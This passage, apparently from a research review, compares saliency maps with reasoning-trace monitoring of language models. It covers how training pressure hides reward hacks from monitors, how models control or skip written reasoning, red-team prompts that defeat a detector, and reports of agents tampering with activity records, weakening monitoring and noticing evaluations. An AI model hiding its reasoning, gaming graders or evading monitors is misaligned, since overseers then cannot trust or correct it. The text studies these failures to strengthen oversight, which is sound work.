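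A keyword search would have lost much of its evidence, but a monitor that interpreted the whole trace could still have detected up to 64% of the hacks at the end, compared with 89% at the start. These figures depend on what counts as a mention, as Young's three classifiers showed for hints. If a model begins to describe its hacks in blander language, a strict classifier will count some of them as unmentioned.

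In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the trace caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the increase in hack-like solutions, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its grader without any penalty on the trace, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with planted hints.

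### Pressure from ordinary training

Traces can also become less informative without this kind of mistake. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded a maze-solving model only for correct paths, regardless of whether its traces were valid. The model became more accurate but produced valid traces less often.

A model can also learn to explain a task separately from learning to do it. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found that some features inside the network calculate the sum, while others work like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. It had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, who do carry the one. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it wasn't a reasoning trace,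 but models learn to write traces partly from the same kind of text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at ordinary training more broadly. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model can reason without a trace and by how well it can follow instructions about what its trace contains, which is called controllability. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training, and models with certain design changes, reason better without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability.

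OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. A model that can reason more without writing it down has less need to include an incriminating step in its trace, and a model with more control over its trace would be better able to leave that step out. Having either ability does not mean that a model is hiding anything.

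Developers may not notice such a change. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring controllability didn't exist. Weaker Gemini models also have more control than OpenAI's models. Past pressure on their traces could explain this, but so could other differences in training, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

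The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen a similar trend in pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Such tests are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested.

### Deliberate and accidental distortion

Heo et al. and Anders et al. had to include the maps in the training objective to make them misleading. Ordinary training doesn't include them, so it doesn't push a map towards a particular false explanation. Anders et al. argue that the parts of the gradient that real data don't constrain are then essentially random, which helps explain why gradient maps look so noisy. This noise can make a map useless, but it is unlikely to make a biased bank look fair.

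A reasoning trace can become distorted without anyone manipulating it, because the model writes it in the course of earning its reward. A misplaced penalty was enough to do this at Google, as was penalising only the output in the toy environments and rewarding only correct answers in the maze study. The distortion can also remove exactly the sentences a monitor needs, as when training penalises mentions of cheating, whereas the noise in a gradient is unrelated to what the viewer is looking for.

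The two cases also differ in who is misled. In the income classifier example, the developer knows that the map is misleading and shows it to a regulator. With an accidental penalty, the developer may be misled, because fewer mentions of cheating look like progress. Google could see what had happened because it also examined the solutions.

Distorting a saliency map does not necessarily change how the network reaches its answers, because the map is computed afterwards. The deletion test suggested that the retrained DenseNet121 still relied on much the same pixels. An investigator who doubts the map can apply another method to the network, such as the corrected gradient.

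A model writes its trace before its answer, so training pressure on the trace may change the model's computation as well as what it writes. If training removes a step the model was using, the model may lose the ability that depends on it, do the same work in its internal activations, or write the step in words that a monitor doesn't recognise. In the first case, the penalty has changed the behaviour, perhaps for the better. In the other two, the model may behave as before but be harder to monitor. The results from Google and the toy environments concern what the models wrote and did, so we can't tell from them how the internal computation changed. OpenAI's finding that better base models reason better without a trace suggests that future models will find it easier to do such steps without writing them down.

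Korbak and colleagues say monitorability may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Those should include decisions about how to reward answers, since these can change the trace unintentionally. But Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that rewarding traces for being informative about the model's own output made them easier to monitor.

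## How well people and automated monitors use explanations

An explanation is useful if it helps a reader reach the right verdict more often. A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful, because the reader can misread or ignore it. Usefulness is also hard to measure, because the reader usually sees the network's answer too and may reach the verdict from that alone.

### Finding defective classifiers

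In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. Participants looked at photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

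One classifier was sound, another relied on the background of the photograph, a third had learned from wrong labels, and a fourth had random weights in its top layer. In a fifth condition, the photographs showed breeds outside the classifier's training data. The table gives the median ratings for the first three conditions.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
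| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier that had learned from wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. The same was true in the tests with random weights and unfamiliar breeds. When the classifier relied on the background, most participants noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. The maps can reveal such reliance. In a separate test without participants, maps of a classifier that had learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds did highlight the background.

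Everyone in the study saw a map, so the study can't show how much the maps added. Most people can also tell when a classifier has mislabelled a dog. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the predictions when they know nothing about the task.

### Cues the user doesn't know about

An engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays may not know that it relies on a hospital's tag printed on the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained networks on images in which one class always had a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class it had accompanied in training, and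 required a normal network to stay below 10% for every cue.

They also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants again rated a dog classifier from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues, but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, while others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions.

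| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to clearly reject the reliant network, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. The maps may have helped a little, since unwarned participants gave the reliant network a median of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation, and the effect was statistically significant. But a one-point difference in medians is weak evidence. Warned participants who saw no explanation even gave the reliant network a median one point higher than the normal network's.

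Part of the problem is that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The engineer would have to look at the map for a tagged X-ray, and even that map could mislead. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They used SSIM, a measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1.

| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, doesn't | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, doesn't |
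|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps looked slightly more like the tag when the network didn't rely on it. A bright tag on the map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag, unless the engineer can compare the map with one from a normal network. The methods struggled more with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues.

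### Scoring a monitor of traces

The length of reasoning traces also makes them hard for people to use. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long traces were repetitive and badly organised. Several couldn't follow how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. To check a step, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew.

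An automated monitor can read much more text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues test such monitors in three ways:

- Intervention tests add something to the prompt, as hint tests do, and check whether the monitor can tell from the trace that it influenced the response.
- Process tests check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took, such as the lemmas in a proof.
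- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a property of the response, such as whether it is harmful.

These tests may not all measure the same quality. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of them to compare 12 models and found that the relationship between monitorability and controllability depended on the test.

Guan and colleagues' score multiplies a monitor's success rates on positive and negative cases, so a useless monitor scores low even when the behaviour is rare and its ordinary accuracy can be high. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that always answers "no cheating" is 99% accurate but scores 0 on this measure because it detects none of the cheating.

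Chance can also make an intervention appear to have an effect when it has none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sampling 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without, and using separate responses to select the prompts and to score the monitor. Suppose a hint has no effect and the model gives the hinted answer half the time. With samples of this size, the hinted answer would still appear at least 20 percentage points more often with the hint in about 8% of questions. A researcher who selected those questions and scored the monitor on the same responses would penalize the monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist.

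The tests leave out some real influences. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) treats an outcome as caused by the intervention only if it wouldn't have happened without it. If a professor's opinion changes how a model reasons but not what it answers, that influence doesn't count, though an auditor might want to know about it.

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, even though people complained about length. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning on every test.

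A monitor can score well without help from the trace. For example, if a model edits a test file so that its program passes, a monitor might catch this from the edit alone. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore uses separate monitors that see only the trace, only the actions, or everything. Comparing the monitor that sees everything with the one that sees only the actions gives the best measure of what the trace adds.

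### Detecting a clue that the model doesn't mention

METR argued that a trace can be useful for monitoring without being fully faithful. To test this, it needed cases where its researchers could be confident that a model had used a clue. Multiple-choice questions were unsuitable because a model could correct a wrong answer without one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 science questions wrong on its first attempt, and when it tried them again without a clue, it got 16 right.

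METR collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are almost impossible to guess. For each of three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B), the researchers kept the problems that the model failed in all ten attempts and added a clue that gave away the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to calculations hidden in emails or computer code.

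METR judged the traces by two standards. The strict standard requires a trace to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step from the clue to the answer. METR's made-up trace about multiplying 8 by 2 in a dream meets only the relaxed standard. Among 21,272 traces in which the model needed to write to work out the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

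They then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue and correctly passed 96.2% of those in which it hadn't, a score of about 0.96 on Guan and colleagues' measure. Some clues were so simple that the models could decode them without writing, and often didn't mention them. Even in these cases, o3 caught the use of a clue 99% of the time on average. This makes sense if a model that can't solve a problem also has difficulty writing a convincing solution.

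Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would defeat the detector or make the traces less faithful. In one prompt, they told the model to shout "Eureka!" and state its answer, and in another, to write like a caveman who feels answers from trees and stars. The traces became less faithful on easy clues, but they were so strange that o3 could still detect that the model wasn't solving the problem normally.

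The detector's job was probably easier than it would be in practice. The problems with clues were harder than those without, and METR acknowledges that o3 might have detected the difference. Running a detector on only the problem and the answer would show how much this mattered. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

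False alarms would also be a problem if the behaviour were rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 runs involve misconduct and the detector performs as well as it did here. It would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 runs without misconduct, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That might be acceptable for choosing which runs to investigate, but not for blocking runs automatically.

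METR limits its optimism to complex behaviour. It expects that a model could take a job applicant's race or sex into account, or flatter a user, without leaving any sign in the trace.

### A jury that had the reference answer

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs, including the reference answer. One example is the jury that accepted a false claim about how C measures strings. Li and colleagues used this jury of three OpenAI models to grade three open models that looked for security flaws in code. The jurors voted on whether a flaw existed, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it, and a fixed rule turned the votes into one of three labels.

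The table compares the jury's labels with a human expert's for 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B.

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (16) | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Partially correct (12) | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct (31) | 8 | 9 | 14 |

The jury matched the human label in 25 of 59 cases (42%). Someone who always answered "correct" would have been right in 31 (53%). The jury also fell short of this baseline for the other two models. A second human expert, who saw exactly what the jury saw, agreed with the first moderately well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts scored 0.56, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them.

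The figure of 0.42 isn't an estimate of the jury's accuracy on ordinary code, because Li and colleagues deliberately included more cases that the monitor was likely to get wrong. The jury graded poorly, but its verdicts were more useful than the comparison suggests, because they could have helped someone decide which analyses to check. When the jury called an analysis correct, the human expert agreed in 14 of 17 cases. On the simpler task of separating correct analyses from flawed ones, it caught 25 of the 28 flawed analyses and passed 14 of the 31 correct ones. That gives about 0.40 on Guan and colleagues' measure, on which always answering "correct" would score 0.

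A stronger monitor might well have done better with the same traces. A second jury, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, separated correct from flawed analyses more accurately, though Google's model gave usable votes on only 15 of the 59 cases. This makes it hard to accept the view in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) that monitorability is intrinsic to the monitored model and independent of the monitor's abilities. A low score may reflect only the monitor's limited knowledge of C.

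### A rule that never reads the trace

In their second study, Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They took 11 questions on which this hint changed the model's answer from right to wrong, and 11 on which the model kept the right answer. GPT-5.4 classified all 22 cases correctly when given the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer.

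A much simpler rule that ignores the trace did just as well. Under this rule, the hint changed the answer if the final answer is the professor's, and didn't if it is the correct one. The monitor's perfect result is therefore no evidence that the trace helped.

The answer-only rule achieves the same apparent success as GPT-5.4 without access to the traces, much as the edge detector matched the apparent success of saliency maps without access to the network. These comparisons don't prove that the traces and the network are irrelevant. GPT-5.4 may have used the traces, just as guided backpropagation turned out to depend on the network.

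It is unclear how well a monitor would have done with only the traces. In the larger set these cases came from, 73% of 30 clearly labelled traces mentioned the professor. The answer had changed in only nine of the 30, so at least 13 of the 21 traces with unchanged answers also mentioned the professor. A monitor that flagged every mention would have raised a false alarm on each of those.

The monitor's success also didn't help Li and colleagues find out how the hint worked inside the model. They copied internal activations from runs without the hint into runs with it, looking for a place where this would restore the right answer, but none of their seven analyses isolated one. Because a monitor can succeed without anyone understanding the behaviour, they propose a reporting standard that treats successful monitoring and understanding as separate claims.

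### Tasks chosen because reading fails

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found the same shortcut while designing a set of tests. When a professor's hint could point to a wrong answer, monitors could often detect its influence just by checking whether the model had answered correctly. The researchers therefore made the hint always point to the correct answer, so that a model would give the same answer whether it deferred to the professor or worked the problem out. GPT-5.2, reading only the traces, then scored 0.77 on the kind of question used to develop the test. On everyday practical problems, such as how to remove permanent marker from furniture, it scored 0.46, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

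*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (ICML 2026) includes this task in its testbed of nine. Both human reviewers and leading language models with carefully tuned prompts often did no better than chance.

In another task, the monitor reads part of a trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To find the right answer, the researchers let the model continue 50 times from the same point and kept only the cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. One version of the GPT-5.2 monitor always predicted that the model would stop, although it did so in only half the cases. Probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, did far better. Given one case where the model would stop and one where it wouldn't, they ranked the stopping case higher more than 90% of the time.

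The testbed can't be used to estimate how often reading a trace fails in general, because Ivanova and colleagues favoured tasks on which a language model reading the trace fell short. According to *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, an earlier version with five tasks, they did this because running a language model on the trace was often enough for simple detection, which had made existing monitoring tests too easy.

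Failure on some of these tasks wouldn't be evidence that a trace is unfaithful either. In one task, Qwen answers a moral dilemma 200 times, and the monitor has to tell from a single trace whether it led to the common answer or the rare one. When asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting, Qwen said yes 77% of the time. A trace that argues for loyalty to the sibling could accurately record how the model reached its answer without any sign that the answer is unusual. Ivanova and colleagues accept that this task may be impossible.

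The results are more worrying on tasks where the monitor missed evidence that was available, such as predicting when Qwen would stop. But probes weren't a general solution. When predicting how confident the model would say it was, they did best on ethical dilemmas like those in their training data but scored near zero on mathematical puzzles. No single method was best across the nine tasks. Choosing a method for each task based on its results on familiar data beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

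## Evidence from medical imaging and from frontier AI models

Radiologists can check a saliency map by marking where the disease appears on an X-ray. AI developers can't check a reasoning trace this way because nobody can mark where the real reasoning happens in a language model, so they measure the abilities a model would need to keep its reasoning out of its trace. Neither check measures faithfulness directly.

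### Whether maps find the disease

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, one for detecting pneumothorax (air collecting around the lung) and one for detecting pneumonia. They trained networks to detect only whether the disease was present, then compared the saliency maps with the regions that the datasets mark as diseased.

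Their score measures how well each map picks out the pixels in the marked region. At any cut-off for highlighting, precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the fraction of the image that the region covers.

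| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all marked regions in the training and validation sets | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to mark the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average of the marked regions is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the classifier. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than this average on either dataset. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad's maps matched the marked regions better when the network had random weights than when it had trained weights.

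The networks in the last row had an advantage because they were trained with the marked regions and the classifiers were not. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of explanations, but it is the right one for a doctor who wants to find the disease. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network for that purpose.

They also repeated the randomisation test. A method passed if its maps of the same X-ray before and after randomising the network were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI failed on both, but its maps matched the marked regions better with trained weights than with random ones, so they depended at least partly on the network. Guided backpropagation passed on both, while plain gradients failed on pneumothorax, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found on photographs. This may be partly because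 the pass mark is stricter for noisy methods, whose maps of different images already have little in common.

To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two maps of each X-ray using SSIM, on which identical images score 1. XRAI scored highest, with 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia, and SmoothGrad scored lowest, with 0.176 and 0.270. But an edge detector would score 1 because it ignores the network, so some of XRAI's stability may come from the same weakness that made it fail the randomisation test. A low score isn't always a fault, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

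None of the eight methods passed every test. Clinicians may still like a method that fails. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly. They also cite one in which saliency maps improved clinicians' readings no more than the network's prediction alone did.

### Comparison with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on X-rays from Stanford's public CheXpert collection. The study covered ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lung, and devices such as tubes. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the study used three network designs, with an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of design and method.

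Radiologists don't agree perfectly on where a finding is, so a map shouldn't have to match any one of them exactly. To allow for this, two radiologists drew the benchmark's reference regions, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how well a human expert would do (*Beyond Diagnosis*, 2025). One measure, the hit rate, is the share of findings for which the map's most representative point, or the point a radiologist picked, falls inside the reference region.

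The saliency methods performed worse than the radiologists. For GradCAM, the gap was widest on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Its maps were also less accurate when the network's confidence was low, which is when a doctor has most reason to look at them.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives figures for 520 CheXpert findings that also have a radiologist benchmark.

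| | Hit rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.8% | 86.2–91.5% |
| GradCAM on DenseNet-121 | 57.5% | 52.9–61.9% |
| GradCAM on a vision transformer | 38.1% | 33.6–42.5% |

These X-rays came from a different hospital than the networks' training images, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. On 191 marked findings from the original hospital, GradCAM's hit rate was only 48.7% with DenseNet-121 and 18.8% with the transformer.

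### Why agreement with a radiologist isn't faithfulness

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest. A network may learn that X-rays with a tube usually come from patients with a pneumothorax, and then detect the tube instead of the disease. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the marked region, so a faithful map of this network would score badly, much as a correct map could fail the pointing game.

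The benchmark therefore tests whether a map is useful for finding disease. Doctors also want maps for checking the model. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a heat map could help them see whether a model is mistakenly focusing on irrelevant parts of the image. The benchmark penalises the map that highlights the tube, which is the map they would need for this check.

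A map can also agree with radiologists because the heart is in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray. The map could highlight that area without responding to the particular patient. This may help explain why GradCAM's hit rate for enlarged hearts with DenseNet-121 was 96.4% at the original hospital, about twice its overall rate there.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each predicted box with boxes of the same size in other positions. If a displaced box scores as well as the original, the original's score is not evidence that the radiologist or model located the disease. On the annotations from Saporta and colleagues' study, the radiologists beat this baseline in all four versions of the comparison, while the models beat it in none. The correction makes the benchmark a better test of localisation, but the benchmark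 still can't show whether a network was using the tube.

### Whether models can control their traces

Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about what its trace contains. It matters for safety because a model that could deliberately omit a plan from its trace could deceive anyone who relied on the trace.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test called CoT-Control. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace. For example, a model might have to solve a science question while avoiding certain keywords in its reasoning, writing only in lowercase, or adding a given word to each sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

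Scores for the 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding wasn't the reason for the low scores. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

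Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off. Models that reasoned for longer had less control. Some of that drop would happen even if a model's skill stayed the same, because a longer trace gives the model more chances to break the rule. A model that breaks the rule in one sentence out of 100 will get through a 50-sentence trace without a mistake about 61% of the time, but through a 500-sentence trace less than 1% of the time. The drop still helps a monitor, which may need only one revealing sentence.

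OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. It said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It described the test as an early warning and planned to publish the scores of future leading models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The low scores may also understate what those models could do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* cites work in which a small amount of extra training, stronger prompts, and worked examples each raised measured controllability. A model that fails to follow a simple request may therefore be close to being able to follow it.

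### What makes the two abilities grow

OpenAI's November 2026 study linked a second ability, reasoning without a trace, to lower perplexity before further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid lowering it without giving up much of what makes their models better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity have less monitorable chains of thought, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The evidence is a correlation across models, which may also differ in size and training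 data.

According to reports cited by draganover, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once. More passes would allow a longer chain of unwritten reasoning steps, which would weaken the argument that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks.

The findings on reinforcement learning seem to conflict. In March, OpenAI reported that one open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI found that controllability can rise. Both may be right, because the March result came from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems doesn't train a model to follow instructions about its trace, whereas rewarding it for following a user's detailed instructions might. If so, the effect depends on what developers reward,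 and a result from one training run is weak evidence about another.

### Forty minutes of mathematics without a trace

AISI measured the same two abilities in its pre-release tests of new models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model could only solve problems this way that would take the student about 6 minutes.

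The minutes estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model's silent reasoning is. A student might spend half an hour on approaches that fail, while a model might recognise the right one at once or work on several parts of the problem in parallel. A nearly sevenfold rise in minutes therefore needn't mean that Astra can do a chain of dependent steps seven times as long.

It is also unclear what the result means for dangerous behaviour, because nobody has measured the difficulty of planning sabotage on the scale used for the maths problems. If planning sabotage were like a 20-minute maths problem, Astra might be able to do so without writing out its reasoning when earlier models could not. But skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to planning around people and security systems.

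Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when the researchers asked them to, but they still had trouble sustaining this over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

This limit applies to OpenAI's tests too. A model that can avoid a keyword on request may never have a reason to hide anything, and a model that wants to hide a plan may not be as good or as bad at it as it is at writing in lowercase. OpenAI says the ideal test would use models that pursue harmful goals on their own, and that its instructions cover only a narrow range of ways to control a trace. *The First Few Tokens Matter* leaves open whether higher controllability lowers monitorability at all, but it cites one study in which controllability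 predicted how much models obscured their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring.

There is some evidence about what models do unprompted. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of its internal workloads, but that their reasoning was still transparent in these cases. This is reassuring only about the cases OpenAI found, because it would have been less likely to find a case in which an agent had successfully hidden its reasoning.

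Tests of monitorability itself provide more direct evidence. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which says that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra is also much better than earlier models at working without a trace, but one model isn't enough to show that this ability made its traces less incriminating.

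### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its trace. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them they were being monitored.

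A model that raises the possibility of a test may not believe it, or may believe it and still behave as usual. But at a rate of 96%, the model would fail to mention the possibility in only about 20 of 500 runs, which leaves testers with very little to compare against. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would still produce 20 clean runs about 5% of the time. Those runs may also be unusual in some way that made the scenario more convincing.

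If testers learn about a model's suspicion from what it writes, a lower figure for the next model could mean either that it is less suspicious or that it has stopped writing its suspicions down. Google's accidental penalty made openly discussed shortcuts less common in a similarly misleading way.

Tests of saliency maps don't have this problem. GradCAM applies the same formula to an X-ray whether or not a researcher is checking it, and an ordinary classifier's training doesn't reward it for distinguishing the two situations.

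### How long a verdict lasts

A saliency method is a fixed formula, so a finding about it can stay useful for years. Gradient times input, for instance, will always fail the shift test because of its formula. Empirical findings can last too. Saporta and colleagues reported in 2022 that GradCAM fell well short of radiologists, and the 2026 hospital study still found a gap of more than 30 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on the network, and it differed between DenseNet-121 and the transformer, so a hospital would still have to check its own classifier.

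A model writes its own reasoning trace, so changing the model in effect changes the explanation method too. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, AI safety researchers were saying that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Anyone who had argued in March that a system was safe because its developer could read its reasoning would have needed new evidence before replacing the model with Astra.

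New models can also do better than old results suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention the hints it used, but the later Claude Opus 4.8 almost always acknowledged complex hints. The two tests used different hints, so this comparison doesn't measure progress, but the Sonnet result is a poor guide to how Opus 4.8 behaves.

However, in May 2026 AISI predicted that the conditions that oversight depends on would weaken unless developers acted. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that some of the properties that support monitoring were weakening faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that this decline will reverse by itself.

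## Which remedies carry over from saliency maps to reasoning traces

Researchers have tried to fix saliency maps by averaging them, by training networks whose maps are more stable, by building networks that need no separate explanation, and by testing maps before relying on them. Each remedy has a counterpart for reasoning traces. How well a remedy transfers depends on whether traces fail for the same reason maps do.

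### Averaging over many samples

SmoothGrad makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, computes their gradient maps, and averages the maps. Like smoothing the network, this keeps the map of max(x₁, x₂) from flipping when x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, but the averaged map describes the neighbourhood of the input rather than the exact point.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved a guarantee for averaged maps. Suppose the noise has size σ, every averaged score lies between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change the image by at most ρ in total (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A pixel with score a cannot fall behind a pixel with score b if

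Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ b

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.3, for example, a pixel that scores 0.90 stays ahead of any pixel that scores 0.86 or less. Comparing pixels in this way gives a minimum number of top-ranked pixels that must stay at the top.

Levine and colleagues got almost no guarantee from ordinary SmoothGrad on ImageNet, even with 8,192 noisy copies instead of the usual 50. The guarantee needs clear gaps between scores, so they gave the highest-ranked pixels in each noisy copy a score of 1 and the rest 0, then averaged those scores. This version produced similar-looking maps with useful guarantees.

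The guarantees cover only tiny changes, though. The published ImageNet curves use ρ = 0.03, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, so changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.03 reaches the limit. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack could change every value by about that much, making the total change roughly 400 times as large. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be certified as perfectly stable.

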